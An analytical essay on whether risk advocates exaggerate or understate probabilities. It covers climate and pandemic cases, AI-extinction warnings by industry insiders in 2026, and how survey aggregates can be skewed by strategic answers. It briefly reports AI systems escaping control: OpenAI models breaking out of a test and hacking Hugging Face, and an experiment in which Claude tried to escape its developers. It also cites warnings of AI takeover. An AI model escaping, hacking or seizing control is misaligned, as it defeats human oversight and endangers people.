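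Carelessness still seems more likely than fraud, because someone trying to deceive readers would be unlikely to leave two contradictory sentences side by side. But people may check a figure less carefully when it suits their cause, and may leave it uncorrected after noticing an error. Syed Iqbal Hasnain, the glaciologist whom journalists had credited with the 2035 date, told The Christian Science Monitor that he had noticed the error ten years earlier and had not sought a correction.

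### Twelve years and six billion deaths

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that limiting global warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. The *Guardian* reported this as meaning that the world had 12 years to limit a climate catastrophe. Three months later the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said that the world would end in 12 years if people didn't address climate change. She later said that nobody should have taken this literally.

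The IPCC had stated a condition for meeting a target, but the slogan presented it as a date for disaster. In 2019 Myles Allen, one of the report's lead authors, asked protesters to stop saying that something globally terrible would happen in 2030. He explained that harm was already occurring and would grow with each half degree, with no sudden change at 1.5 °C. Other researchers warned that a deadline could make people fatalistic as it approached and cynical once it passed. No survey appears to have isolated the slogan's effect on trust.

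In August 2019 Roger Hallam, a co-founder of the protest group Extinction Rebellion, told the BBC that science predicted the deaths of six billion people this century. Scientists who reviewed the claim for the fact-checking site Climate Feedback found no support for it. The World Health Organization had estimated that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, malnutrition, malaria and diarrhoea, or about five million over 20 years. That estimate leaves out war and many other possible causes, so the true figure could be far higher, but it gives no basis for predicting billions.

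That October the BBC presenter Andrew Neil asked another member of the group, Zion Lights, for the scientific basis of its claims about billions of deaths. Lights had to defend Hallam's exaggerated number but couldn't support it. She conceded that scientists disputed the claims, then talked about droughts and wildfires.

Hallam may well have believed his figure. If so, a rule against misreporting one's credence would not have stopped him. His mistake was to say that science predicted it. An AI researcher who believes extinction is 90% likely can honestly report that as her own view, but not as an established research finding.

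### A worst case labelled "business as usual"

RCP8.5, the highest of the four standard emissions scenarios that climate modellers adopted around 2011, included a huge expansion of coal use. Its creators described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". According to UnHerd, they meant the upper end of what might happen without climate policy, but some readers took them to be predicting very high emissions. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) notes that people often called it simply "business as usual", which made it sound likely.

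In *Emissions* (2020), Hausfather and Peters asked scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They thought policies already in place would lead to about 3 °C of warming by the end of the century, compared with about 5 °C under RCP8.5. The IPCC judged in 2021 that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 were unlikely.

The climate scientist Michael Mann objected in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020) that Ted Nordhaus had relied on an earlier version of the argument in a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece that dismissed the need for rapid cuts in emissions. Nordhaus founded the Breakthrough Institute, where Hausfather worked. In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think doing so achieved much. Mann was right that opponents use corrections, but they would have had fewer to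 use if the labels had been accurate from the start.

This could happen without anyone lying, because the scenario's creators qualified their description and others repeated it without the qualification. Similarly, a researcher might estimate a 32% chance of extinction if companies race ahead and governments do nothing, and after a few retellings people may describe 32% as her p(doom).

### Failed forecasts and suspicious listeners

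In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) examined 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the catastrophe. Rode and Fischbeck note that people observe such forecasts "only in their failure", since a forecast of apocalypse has no earlier successes to support it.

How badly this reflects on the forecasters depends on the probabilities they had in mind. If each of the 48 disasters had an independent 2% chance of happening, the chance that none would happen was about 38%. If each had a 20% chance, the chance of none was about one in 45,000. The record therefore counts heavily against confident forecasters and only slightly against those warning of a small risk. The disasters weren't independent, because many depended on the same facts about the climate, so the evidence against the confident forecasters is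 weaker than this calculation suggests.

Rode and Fischbeck also found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other forecasters, but forecasts mentioning uncertainty had a smaller online presence. People who follow the subject online will therefore mostly see the less careful forecasts. When those forecasts fail, the public may blame scientists who had hedged.

*Why Some Americans Do Not See Urgency on Climate Change* (Pew Research Center, 2023) draws on interviews with 32 adults who gave climate change low priority and didn't think humans were its main cause. Many said that talk of a crisis made them more suspicious of the speaker's motives. One man recalled footage from 2009 of John Kerry and other senators saying that the polar ice would be gone by 2013 or 2014, and concluded that Americans "have been lied to". Another interviewee said that "alarmist" people want drastic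 policies, which made him doubt their other claims.

These interviews help explain how distrust might spread from one claim to another, but Pew Research Center deliberately chose sceptics, who may have rejected the warnings first and found reasons later. The interviewees also dismissed well-supported warnings, such as the claim that climate change threatens human lives, so an honest advocate would have lost some of them too. In a broader survey that year, Pew found that 53% of Americans had recently felt suspicious of people pushing for climate action when they saw climate news. The survey did not establish how many of them were reacting to exaggeration.

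### The Climategate emails

In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate summit, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and posted more than a thousand emails and other documents online. In the most famous email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Critics said this proved scientists had concealed a fall in global temperatures.

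The decline was in temperatures estimated from certain tree rings. After about 1960 those estimates fell while thermometers showed warming, so Jones had used thermometer readings to complete the line on a graph for the cover of a 1999 report. In 2010 an independent review led by the civil servant Muir Russell concluded that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt and that nothing in their behaviour undermined the IPCC's conclusions. But it criticised their lack of openness and called the graph misleading because Jones had not explained how he had combined the two kinds of data. The reviewers had found that real measurements created a false impression, which is much closer to selective emphasis than to fraud.

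*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared a survey of 2,164 Americans from autumn 2008 with one of 1,001 Americans that began on 24 December 2009. The table shows the change.

| Answer | 2008 | About six weeks after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is happening | 71% | 57% |
| Humans are the main cause | 57% | 47% |
| Somewhat or very worried | 63% | 50% |
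| Trust scientists as a source on global warming | 83% | 74% |

Only 29% of people in the second survey had heard of the emails. Among those who had followed the story at least a little, 53% said it had reduced their trust in climate scientists. That amounts to 12 or 13% of all Americans. 80% of conservatives who had followed the story said they trusted scientists less, compared with 9% of liberals.

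The nine-point fall in trust isn't a sound replacement for the invented ten-point penalty in the earlier calculation about exposing a lie. Trust in scientists isn't the same as a policy's chance of passing, and much else had changed between the surveys. Leiserowitz and colleagues point out that unemployment had risen sharply, newspapers were covering the climate less, and other polls had found belief in global warming falling months before the leak. People are also unreliable judges of what changed their minds, and a conservative who already distrusted climate scientists might have blamed the emails for that distrust.

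Jon Krosnick, who studies public opinion at Stanford, thought that scientists were overreacting and that public regard for them was very unlikely to fall sharply, according to Big Think. By May 2011 trust in scientists was at 76%, slightly higher than just after the leak. The Week's *What impact did 'Climategate' have on public opinion?* reports that William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith studied Google searches and found that the public quickly lost interest in both Climategate and the glacier error. Searches measure curiosity better than trust, but most people never heard of the scandal and others soon forgot it, so it probably did limited damage to trust among the public as a whole.

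The survey also can't measure the effect of clearing the scientists, since Leiserowitz and colleagues carried it out before the inquiries had finished.

### Understatement in climate assessments

While critics accused the IPCC of alarmism, some of its forecasts were proving too mild. In 2001 it projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Summer ice in the Arctic also shrank faster than the models had predicted. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues reviewed such comparisons in *Climate change prediction* (2013) and concluded that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They think scientists demand more evidence for alarming conclusions because the scientific profession values restraint.

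The pattern has exceptions. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, predicted more warming and a faster rise in sea level than followed, and the IPCC's later temperature forecasts were roughly right. Schmidt, replying at RealClimate, thinks the examples of understatement show that scientists prefer evidence they can quantify. That is a good explanation of why the IPCC's 2007 sea-level projections left out future changes in the ice sheets' flow. Several of the authors told Brysse's team that leaving out these changes was the best judgement possible at the time.

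One interview suggests that some scientists may have knowingly published milder figures than they believed. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the ozone hole over Antarctica, told Brysse's team that scientists' best guesses for many future climate scenarios "were actually worse than those in the report". But this was one man's impression, and nobody compared the scientists' private estimates with the published ones. A panel may also honestly report a figure its members can agree on, even if some of them privately expect worse.

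Fear of ridicule may add to the caution, since punishing honest forecasters for a false alarm can make them withhold the next warning. In February 1992 NASA scientists warned that a large ozone hole might open over the Arctic that spring, because they had found high levels of a chemical that helps destroy ozone. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole formed. The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf for political reasons. A NASA spokesman then said it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". The warning had been reasonable, and a severe Arctic ozone hole did form in 2011.

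### The early advice against masks

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He said masks were "NOT effective" in preventing the general public from catching the coronavirus, but that a shortage would endanger health workers and their communities. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, said on television that there was no reason to walk around in a mask. On 3 April the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention began recommending cloth face coverings in public.

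Critics concluded that officials had lied to save masks for hospitals. Fauci gave that conclusion some support in June, when he said public-health experts had worried about the shortage. Many people had also noticed that officials seemed to be calling masks useless for the public but essential for nurses.

Other evidence suggests that officials believed most of what they said. On 5 February Fauci wrote privately to Sylvia Burwell, a former health secretary, that a drugstore mask was not really effective at keeping the virus out and that she didn't need one for her trip. The email became public in 2021. If he had been deceiving the public to protect supplies, he would have had little reason to give a friend the same advice. Ten earlier randomised trials had also failed to show that masks significantly reduced the spread of influenza outside hospitals, and in February officials didn't know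 how often people without symptoms spread the new virus. Officials could also consistently believe that a mask helps a trained nurse who treats infected patients all day more than it helps a shopper.

But failing to find a benefit doesn't show that there is none. Officials could have said, "We don't know whether masks will protect you, and hospitals need them first." Adams made a flat claim that the evidence didn't support. The advice looks like an honest error made worse by false certainty, and the shortage probably made officials less willing to mention their doubts. Fauci's email can't show what Adams believed, so some officials may have deliberately said something false.

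Many people followed the new advice despite the reversal. In a CDC survey a few days later, 62% of Americans who had left home in the previous week said they had worn a cloth face covering, and by mid-May it was 76%. Polls by KFF, a health-research organisation, found that the share of Americans who trusted the CDC for information about the virus fell from 83% in April to 67% in September, while the share who trusted Fauci fell from 78% to 68%. These polls are little help in judging the effect of the mask advice, because the first came after the reversal and the pandemic had become bitterly partisan by the second.

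Fauci gave a clearer example of adjusting a number for its effect. In December 2020 he told the *New York Times* why he had raised his public estimates of the share of people who needed immunity to stop the epidemic. He had said 70 to 75% when polls suggested that only about half of Americans would accept a vaccine. When more were willing, he thought he could "nudge this up a bit" and said 80 to 85%. He said that new scientific evidence had also influenced him and that nobody knew the true figure. He may have chosen only numbers he considered plausible, like someone who thinks the probability of AI catastrophe is between 10% and 40% and picks the figure that suits each audience. But listeners took his numbers as estimates of the immunity needed, and didn't know that they partly reflected his view of what people were ready to hear.

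### What these cases leave out

These episodes are remembered because something went wrong, so they are a poor sample of all exaggerations. Suppose advocates exaggerate 100 times and journalists expose ten of those cases, eight of which damage the advocates' cause. Someone who studies only the exposed cases will conclude that exaggeration backfires 80% of the time. The 90 cases left out might have helped the cause, achieved nothing or led governments to waste money.

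Understatements are less likely than exaggerations to become scandals. Brysse and colleagues knew of no case in which environmentalists or the political left had put comparable pressure on scientists for not being dramatic enough. A list of famous failures will therefore make alarm look riskier than reassurance, even if both mislead people equally often.

It is also hard to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of hostile politics. The climate emails reached an audience that opponents of climate policy had been trying to persuade for two decades, and conservatives and liberals drew almost opposite conclusions from them. No survey could fully separate the effect of the emails from that of the campaign around them, because there was no comparable group of Americans who lived through the same winter without the leak. An advocate deciding whether to exaggerate p(doom) still can't ignore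 hostile politics, because the people most likely to expose her will also want to use what they find for political ends.

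## The public record of AI catastrophe warnings

The leaked climate emails let people compare what scientists told each other with what they told the public. For AI, most of the evidence about private views comes from insiders who chose to speak. Several did so in September 2026, and critics immediately questioned their motives.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's estimate

On 8 September 2026, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In posts on X, he accused both companies of racing to build AI that could improve itself and "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could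 kill us all by the end of the decade". He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

If Coxon is right, those executives have been understating the danger. But he named nobody in that passage and gave no private figures to compare with public ones.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the probability above 10% within the next decade, the estimate Hinton discussed on *Newsnight*. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and was not clearly on track to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be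 more concerned.

Hubinger's estimate covers a longer period than Coxon's warning. If the risk were exactly 10% over ten years and the same every year, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may expect most of the danger to come early, but his number doesn't show whether he does. Some people also misheard the estimate, including KEYT, a local news station, which reported it as under 10%.

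*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September. A similar resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike in 2024 had reached about 6 million. Paddo, a software blogger, thinks Coxon's post spread further because current employees agreed with Coxon. Harford suggests another reason, that the danger was easier to imagine after OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

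### Gaffe, marketing or candour

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people thought Hubinger had either blundered or was deliberately using fear as marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) accepted the statement as an honest description of the work by the person responsible for it.

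The statement could have been both honest and a blunder, since an employee can embarrass his employer by saying what he believes. The computer scientist Cal Newport titled his response *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which is bad publicity for a company preparing to sell shares.

The marketing theory is that fear makes the product sound powerful. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that insiders who warn of extinction are really telling people that their work is supremely important and deserves enormous investment. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) describes a different accusation from Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who thinks Anthropic wants to frighten the government into passing rules that only Anthropic can easily follow.

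The usual reply is that AI researchers said the same things long before the share offering. Hinton had given his estimate of 10 to 20%, Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also notes that others had already made versions of Coxon's warning. This counts against the idea that Anthropic invented the danger to sell shares, but it is a weaker answer to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), which argues that existential risk has been Anthropic's marketing since the company began. However, Amodei was already working on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic was founded.

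Coxon had less to gain than most. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months at Anthropic, two months before he would have received any shares. He still owns part of OpenAI, so he could profit if fear raised its value, though he was accusing OpenAI too. He had also planned the publicity. The *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive 18 minutes before his posts, according to paddo. This doesn't show that he was insincere, because people also arrange press coverage for claims they believe.

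Other evidence also fits the marketing theory badly. In the 1880s Thomas Edison promoted his electrical system by publicising the dangers of a rival's product, alternating current. Hubinger was describing the dangers of his own company's product, and admitting that the company had no plan to make the most advanced version safe. The investor Gavin Baker, speaking on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts, complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and made business harder. The warnings might still please investors while upsetting voters, so Baker and Seymour could both be right.

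Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, reports that Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman softened their warnings about job losses as their companies headed for share offerings. If alarm reliably attracted investors, they would have had a reason to strengthen those warnings. But investors might like hearing that AI is powerful and dislike hearing that it will anger voters by putting them out of work. Amodei and Altman may also have changed their minds.

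Anthropic went public on 19 November. Its shares rose 17% on the first day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The warnings evidently didn't deter enough buyers to prevent this rise, but we can't tell whether they attracted any.

People who dismiss the warnings have financial motives too. Baker worries that bad publicity is hurting AI companies, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang sells the chips they need. In Fortune (2025), Amodei called one of Huang's accusations against him the "most outrageous lie" he had ever heard. 404 Media writes that many critics of the industry would agree with Sacks that fear-mongering serves AI companies, but that the argument would be more compelling coming from someone other than Sacks and Musk. These motives are good reasons to check what each person says, but we can't infer from them what probability any of them believes.

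### Amodei's response

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned systems might do. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and called for coordination first among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

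Coxon and Amodei disagreed about what to do. Coxon had said a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress.

Amodei could sincerely fear extinction and still keep building the technology, though many people find that hard to believe. He might, for example, think the chance of catastrophe is 20% with Anthropic in the race and 25% without it. Coxon himself attributed this kind of reasoning to Anthropic, saying its people believe nobody else will act responsibly. That belief is very convenient for the head of an AI company, and Amodei may have accepted it too easily. If so, he has misjudged the risk, but he is still reporting his estimate honestly.

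Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving the AI industry to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones. Whether he is right about those rules matters a great deal for policy, but we can't infer from it how likely he thinks an AI catastrophe is.

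Amodei has also distanced himself from some of the people who share his concern. In January 2026 he criticised "doomerism" for exaggerated language that reminded him of religion or science fiction, though he thought the world was much closer to real danger than it had been in 2023 (reported in SiliconANGLE, 2026). That November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he rejected the idea that AI is a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that people could make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

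Amodei's "very small" could be consistent with the 25% he gave in 2025, if 25% is his average of a very small risk if people choose well and a much larger one if they don't. A listener who hears only "very small" will miss the larger risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

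### What the critics dispute

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, thinks Coxon is wrong about extinction but welcomes his account of what people at OpenAI and Anthropic are thinking. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) dismisses "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" and says the constant attention to them has made AI's real harms worse. He also defends Coxon against false claims about his career. Marcus adds that the view Coxon describes is presumably not universal at the two companies, which is a fair correction, since Coxon wrote as though everyone building AI shared it.

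In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls Hubinger's 10% "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that nobody measured or calculated it, that there are no past extinctions by AI to compare it with, and that people trust it because of his job. She is right that a percentage from an alignment lead can sound like a research result, and speakers should make clear when it isn't one. But Hubinger did write "I personally think", and sharing a sincere hunch is not dishonest. Shendruk's objection that the number lacks evidence also applies equally to LeCun's 0.01%.

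Shendruk also says someone is probably benefiting from the hype, and that the hype distracts people from harms AI is already causing. The AI Incident Database lists over 1,600 incidents of alleged harm or near harm. These incidents deserve attention whether or not extinction is likely. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did not find that headlines about extinction consistently made people less concerned about present harms.

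Harford points out that people make forecasts for many reasons besides accuracy, including to get attention. The early economic forecaster Roger Babson, for example, built a reputation by advertising the forecasts that came true. Harford contrasts Hubinger's figure with estimates from a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. The project's estimates of the chance of AI killing about a billion people are under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These estimates and Hubinger's can't both be right, but the disagreement is no reason to think he was lying.

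In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular view. He had avoided thinking hard about the subject, partly because he feared having to accept unwelcome moral responsibilities. Someone who avoids the subject for that reason could sincerely give a low estimate because they had never examined the arguments for a higher one.

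### The charge of crying wolf

At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies kept releasing new systems and the world hadn't ended. To prove the charge, critics need a prediction whose date has passed. The best-known warnings of 2023 didn't say when a catastrophe would happen: an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, a one-sentence statement about extinction signed by hundreds of experts, and Yudkowsky's article in *Time*.

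Soon afterwards, a writer who shares these worries asked Twitter users for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had already proved false. Nobody gave a clear example. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and many of them were sympathetic, so some failed predictions may have gone unmentioned.

The replies included several weaker cases. Critics often cite OpenAI's decision to delay releasing GPT-2 in 2019, which the company made because it was worried about misinformation and other misuse, not extinction. In 2023 a non-profit called The Future Society proposed strict rules for a category of models that included some already in use. That looks excessive in hindsight, but someone can support a precaution against a small risk without predicting a disaster. Critics also accused the protest group StopAI of claiming that all models above a similar size risked causing extinction, then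 deleting the claim. If the group did say that, it is the closest of these cases to a false alarm.

Advocates can also raise false alarms without giving a date. In 2024, researchers reported an experiment in which Claude sometimes tried to escape its developers' control. One of the researchers complained that a campaigning account on X had made it sound as though they had caught the model escaping in the wild. The post left out that the researchers had set up the situation themselves. One reader thought the post was a fair summary, but the omission would matter to anyone judging how close the danger was.

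The table lists some warnings that do give a date or period.

| Speaker | Warning | End of the period |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2023 | AI smarter than humans in 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | In one ending, AI kills almost everyone | Mid-2030 |
| Coxon, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | About 2030 |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade | September 2036 |
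| Amodei, September 2026 | A swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | September 2027 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "High risk" of an AI takeover within three years | November 2029 |

None of these periods has ended, so critics can't yet say that events have disproved any of the warnings. They can reasonably complain that such warnings are hard to disprove. Most would not be proved false even if nothing happened, because the speakers said "could" or gave a probability well below 100%. Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates at all.

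Hinton has made at least one confident prediction about AI that failed. In 2016 he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do the job better, but hospitals still need radiologists. This is a reason to doubt his timing, but not to doubt that he believes what he says about extinction.

Christiano's warning is the vaguest in the table. When he joined OpenAI's board in September, he wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years (Forbes Australia, *‘Sock puppets’*, 2026), but he didn't give a probability.

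In 2023 he put the chance of a takeover at 22%, with no three-year limit. If "high" means 20%, he now expects about the same risk to arrive much sooner. If it means 60%, he has become far more pessimistic. Listeners can't tell which he means, and because he hasn't stated a probability, nobody could catch him misreporting it. The word could still mislead people, since one listener may consider a 5% risk of takeover high while another takes "high" to mean "more likely than not".

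### The date in "AI 2027"

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published "AI 2027", a detailed forecast of how AI might surpass humans. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and popular blogger, co-wrote it. In one of its endings, AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has doubted such scenarios for years, attacked the forecast about six weeks before 2027 began. Pinker (2026) notes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. He adds that Alexander gave no dates, but that 2027 was the forecasters' "modal (most likely) year". Readers could easily conclude that the forecasters expected extinction in 2027, although the ending that Pinker quotes puts it in 2030.

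Pinker does report that the authors' median dates were "somewhat longer". The modal year is the single most likely year, while the median is the point by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the two can be far apart. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will surpass humans at 8% in 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest later or never. The modal year is 2027, but there is a 77% chance that AI won't surpass humans by the end of that year, and the median is 2030.

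"AI 2027" therefore didn't misreport its authors' forecast, because it disclosed that their medians were later. But most people would take the title as the authors' best guess for when AI would surpass humans. "AI 2030" would have sounded less urgent and, on the invented figures above, given casual readers a more accurate idea of what the authors believed. The choice of title is a mild case of selective emphasis, and it will make the authors look wrong if AI hasn't surpassed humans by the end of 2027, even though their forecast allowed for that.

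Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth. Alexander's offer is modest evidence that he is sincere, though winning a debate depends partly on skill, and the loser would have to pay whether or not his forecast was wrong.

### Gaps between private and public statements

None of the critics discussed here produced an email in which someone who publicly puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% tells a friend 2%, or the reverse. Either would be clear evidence of misreporting.

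The weaker evidence mostly suggests that people understate their concern in public. Coxon said executives were more afraid than they admitted, although Fortune (2026) reported that the two serving employees confirmed only some of his assertions. Axios reported that dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI had sounded increasingly frightened in conversations over several months. They knew they were talking to journalists, so their remarks weren't fully private. Amodei said that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). That is a serious accusation, but it also helps him present Anthropic as the honest company. Hinton's public estimate of 10 to 20% was lower than the figure he called his own view, though he may have been deferring to colleagues.

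Anthropic's opponents have repeated a remark that Amodei allegedly made in private. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei once predicted Anthropic might become the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". If Amodei did say it, the remark would show enormous ambition, but expecting AI to be that powerful might well make someone more afraid of it.

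Opponents would have a strong incentive to publicise a message in which a well-known advocate admitted to exaggerating p(doom). If many people at Anthropic were exaggerating, one of them would probably have told somebody by now. The lack of a known admission is therefore evidence against widespread exaggeration there, but weak evidence, because people can exaggerate without confessing it to colleagues.

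Nearly all of this evidence concerns people at AI companies, which have a reason to understate the risk because they need to reassure customers and regulators. A charity that raises money by warning about extinction has the opposite incentive. Evidence that executives understate the risk would not show whether the charity's numbers are too high.

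## How strategic answers distort combined estimates of AI risk

Journalists and officials often turn to aggregate estimates because it is hard to tell whether any one speaker's probability is honest. An aggregate estimate is a single figure, such as a mean or median, computed from many people's stated probabilities. A few exaggerators should have less influence on it than they would in a television debate, but how much less depends on which calculation the researchers choose and whether people reached their answers independently.

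### Ten answers and three averages

Suppose a researcher asks ten people for the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and they honestly answer 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 10 and 20%. The mean is 6.6%. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers in order of size, is 5%.

Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the ten odds together, take the tenth root and convert the result back into a probability, which here is 4.8%. Raising one answer from 1% to 2% changes the result about as much as raising it from 10% to 18%, because each roughly doubles the odds.

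The table shows what happens to each figure when some people answer falsely.

| What the ten people do | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answer honestly | 6.6% | 5% | 4.8% |
| Both people at 10% say 90% | 22.6% | 5% | 10.7% |
| One person at 2% and the person at 3% say 50% | 16.1% | 9% | 9.4% |
| The person at 1% says 0.0001% | 6.5% | 5% | 1.9% |

If two people raise their answers from 10% to 90%, the mean more than triples, but the median doesn't change because both were already in the upper half. The median nearly doubles when two people move from the lower half to the upper half, even though they exaggerate less. The geometric mean of odds is most vulnerable to understatement. One person who claims the risk is one in a million cuts it by more than half, and one answer of exactly zero would reduce it to zero.

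Exaggerating can help even someone who only wants the published figure to match her own credence. If the researcher publishes the mean, a person who believes 10% can bring it up to exactly 10% by saying 44%. She gains nothing by exaggerating if the researcher publishes the median instead. But an advocate who wants the public to be more worried than she is still has a reason to exaggerate. If the person who believes 3% says 50%, the median rises from 5% to 6.5%.

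The median can also be unstable when people fall into two camps. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other during the study. If six members of a panel said 20% and five said 0.12%, the median would be 20%, but it would drop to 0.12% if one worried member switched sides. When opinion is this divided, the organisers' choice of whom to invite could affect the median more than any lie.

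### What surveys and panels have found

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated long-term dangers to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts on those dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting short-term events. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

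Those medians conceal enormous disagreement. Shendruk points out that answers in nearly every group ranged from 0% to about 75%.

The way researchers ask the question can matter even more. When researchers in a linked survey of the public asked some people for odds instead of percentages and gave them examples of very unlikely events, the typical estimate of extinction risk fell roughly a millionfold. One of the institute's employees thought the change would affect the tournament's participants less, since most of the experts already had settled views. A commenter replied that even a thousandfold drop would make a massive difference.

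The participants weren't a random sample either. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement tend to take extinction risks unusually seriously. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

The largest set of answers comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and randomly assigned them different wordings of the question about extinction.

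| What the question asked about | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| The same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

The last outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet people gave it a higher probability. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. A journalist could honestly report 5% or 10% as the typical AI researcher's view, and could get 19% by choosing the mean.

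The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Two exaggerators produced the same pattern in the ten-person example, but sincere pessimists would produce it too. More people would have to change their answers to shift the medians than to shift the means. With the wording that drew the fewest high answers, the median was 5% and 41% of respondents gave at least 10%. About another 9% of respondents would have had to raise their answers to 10% or more to lift that median to 10%.

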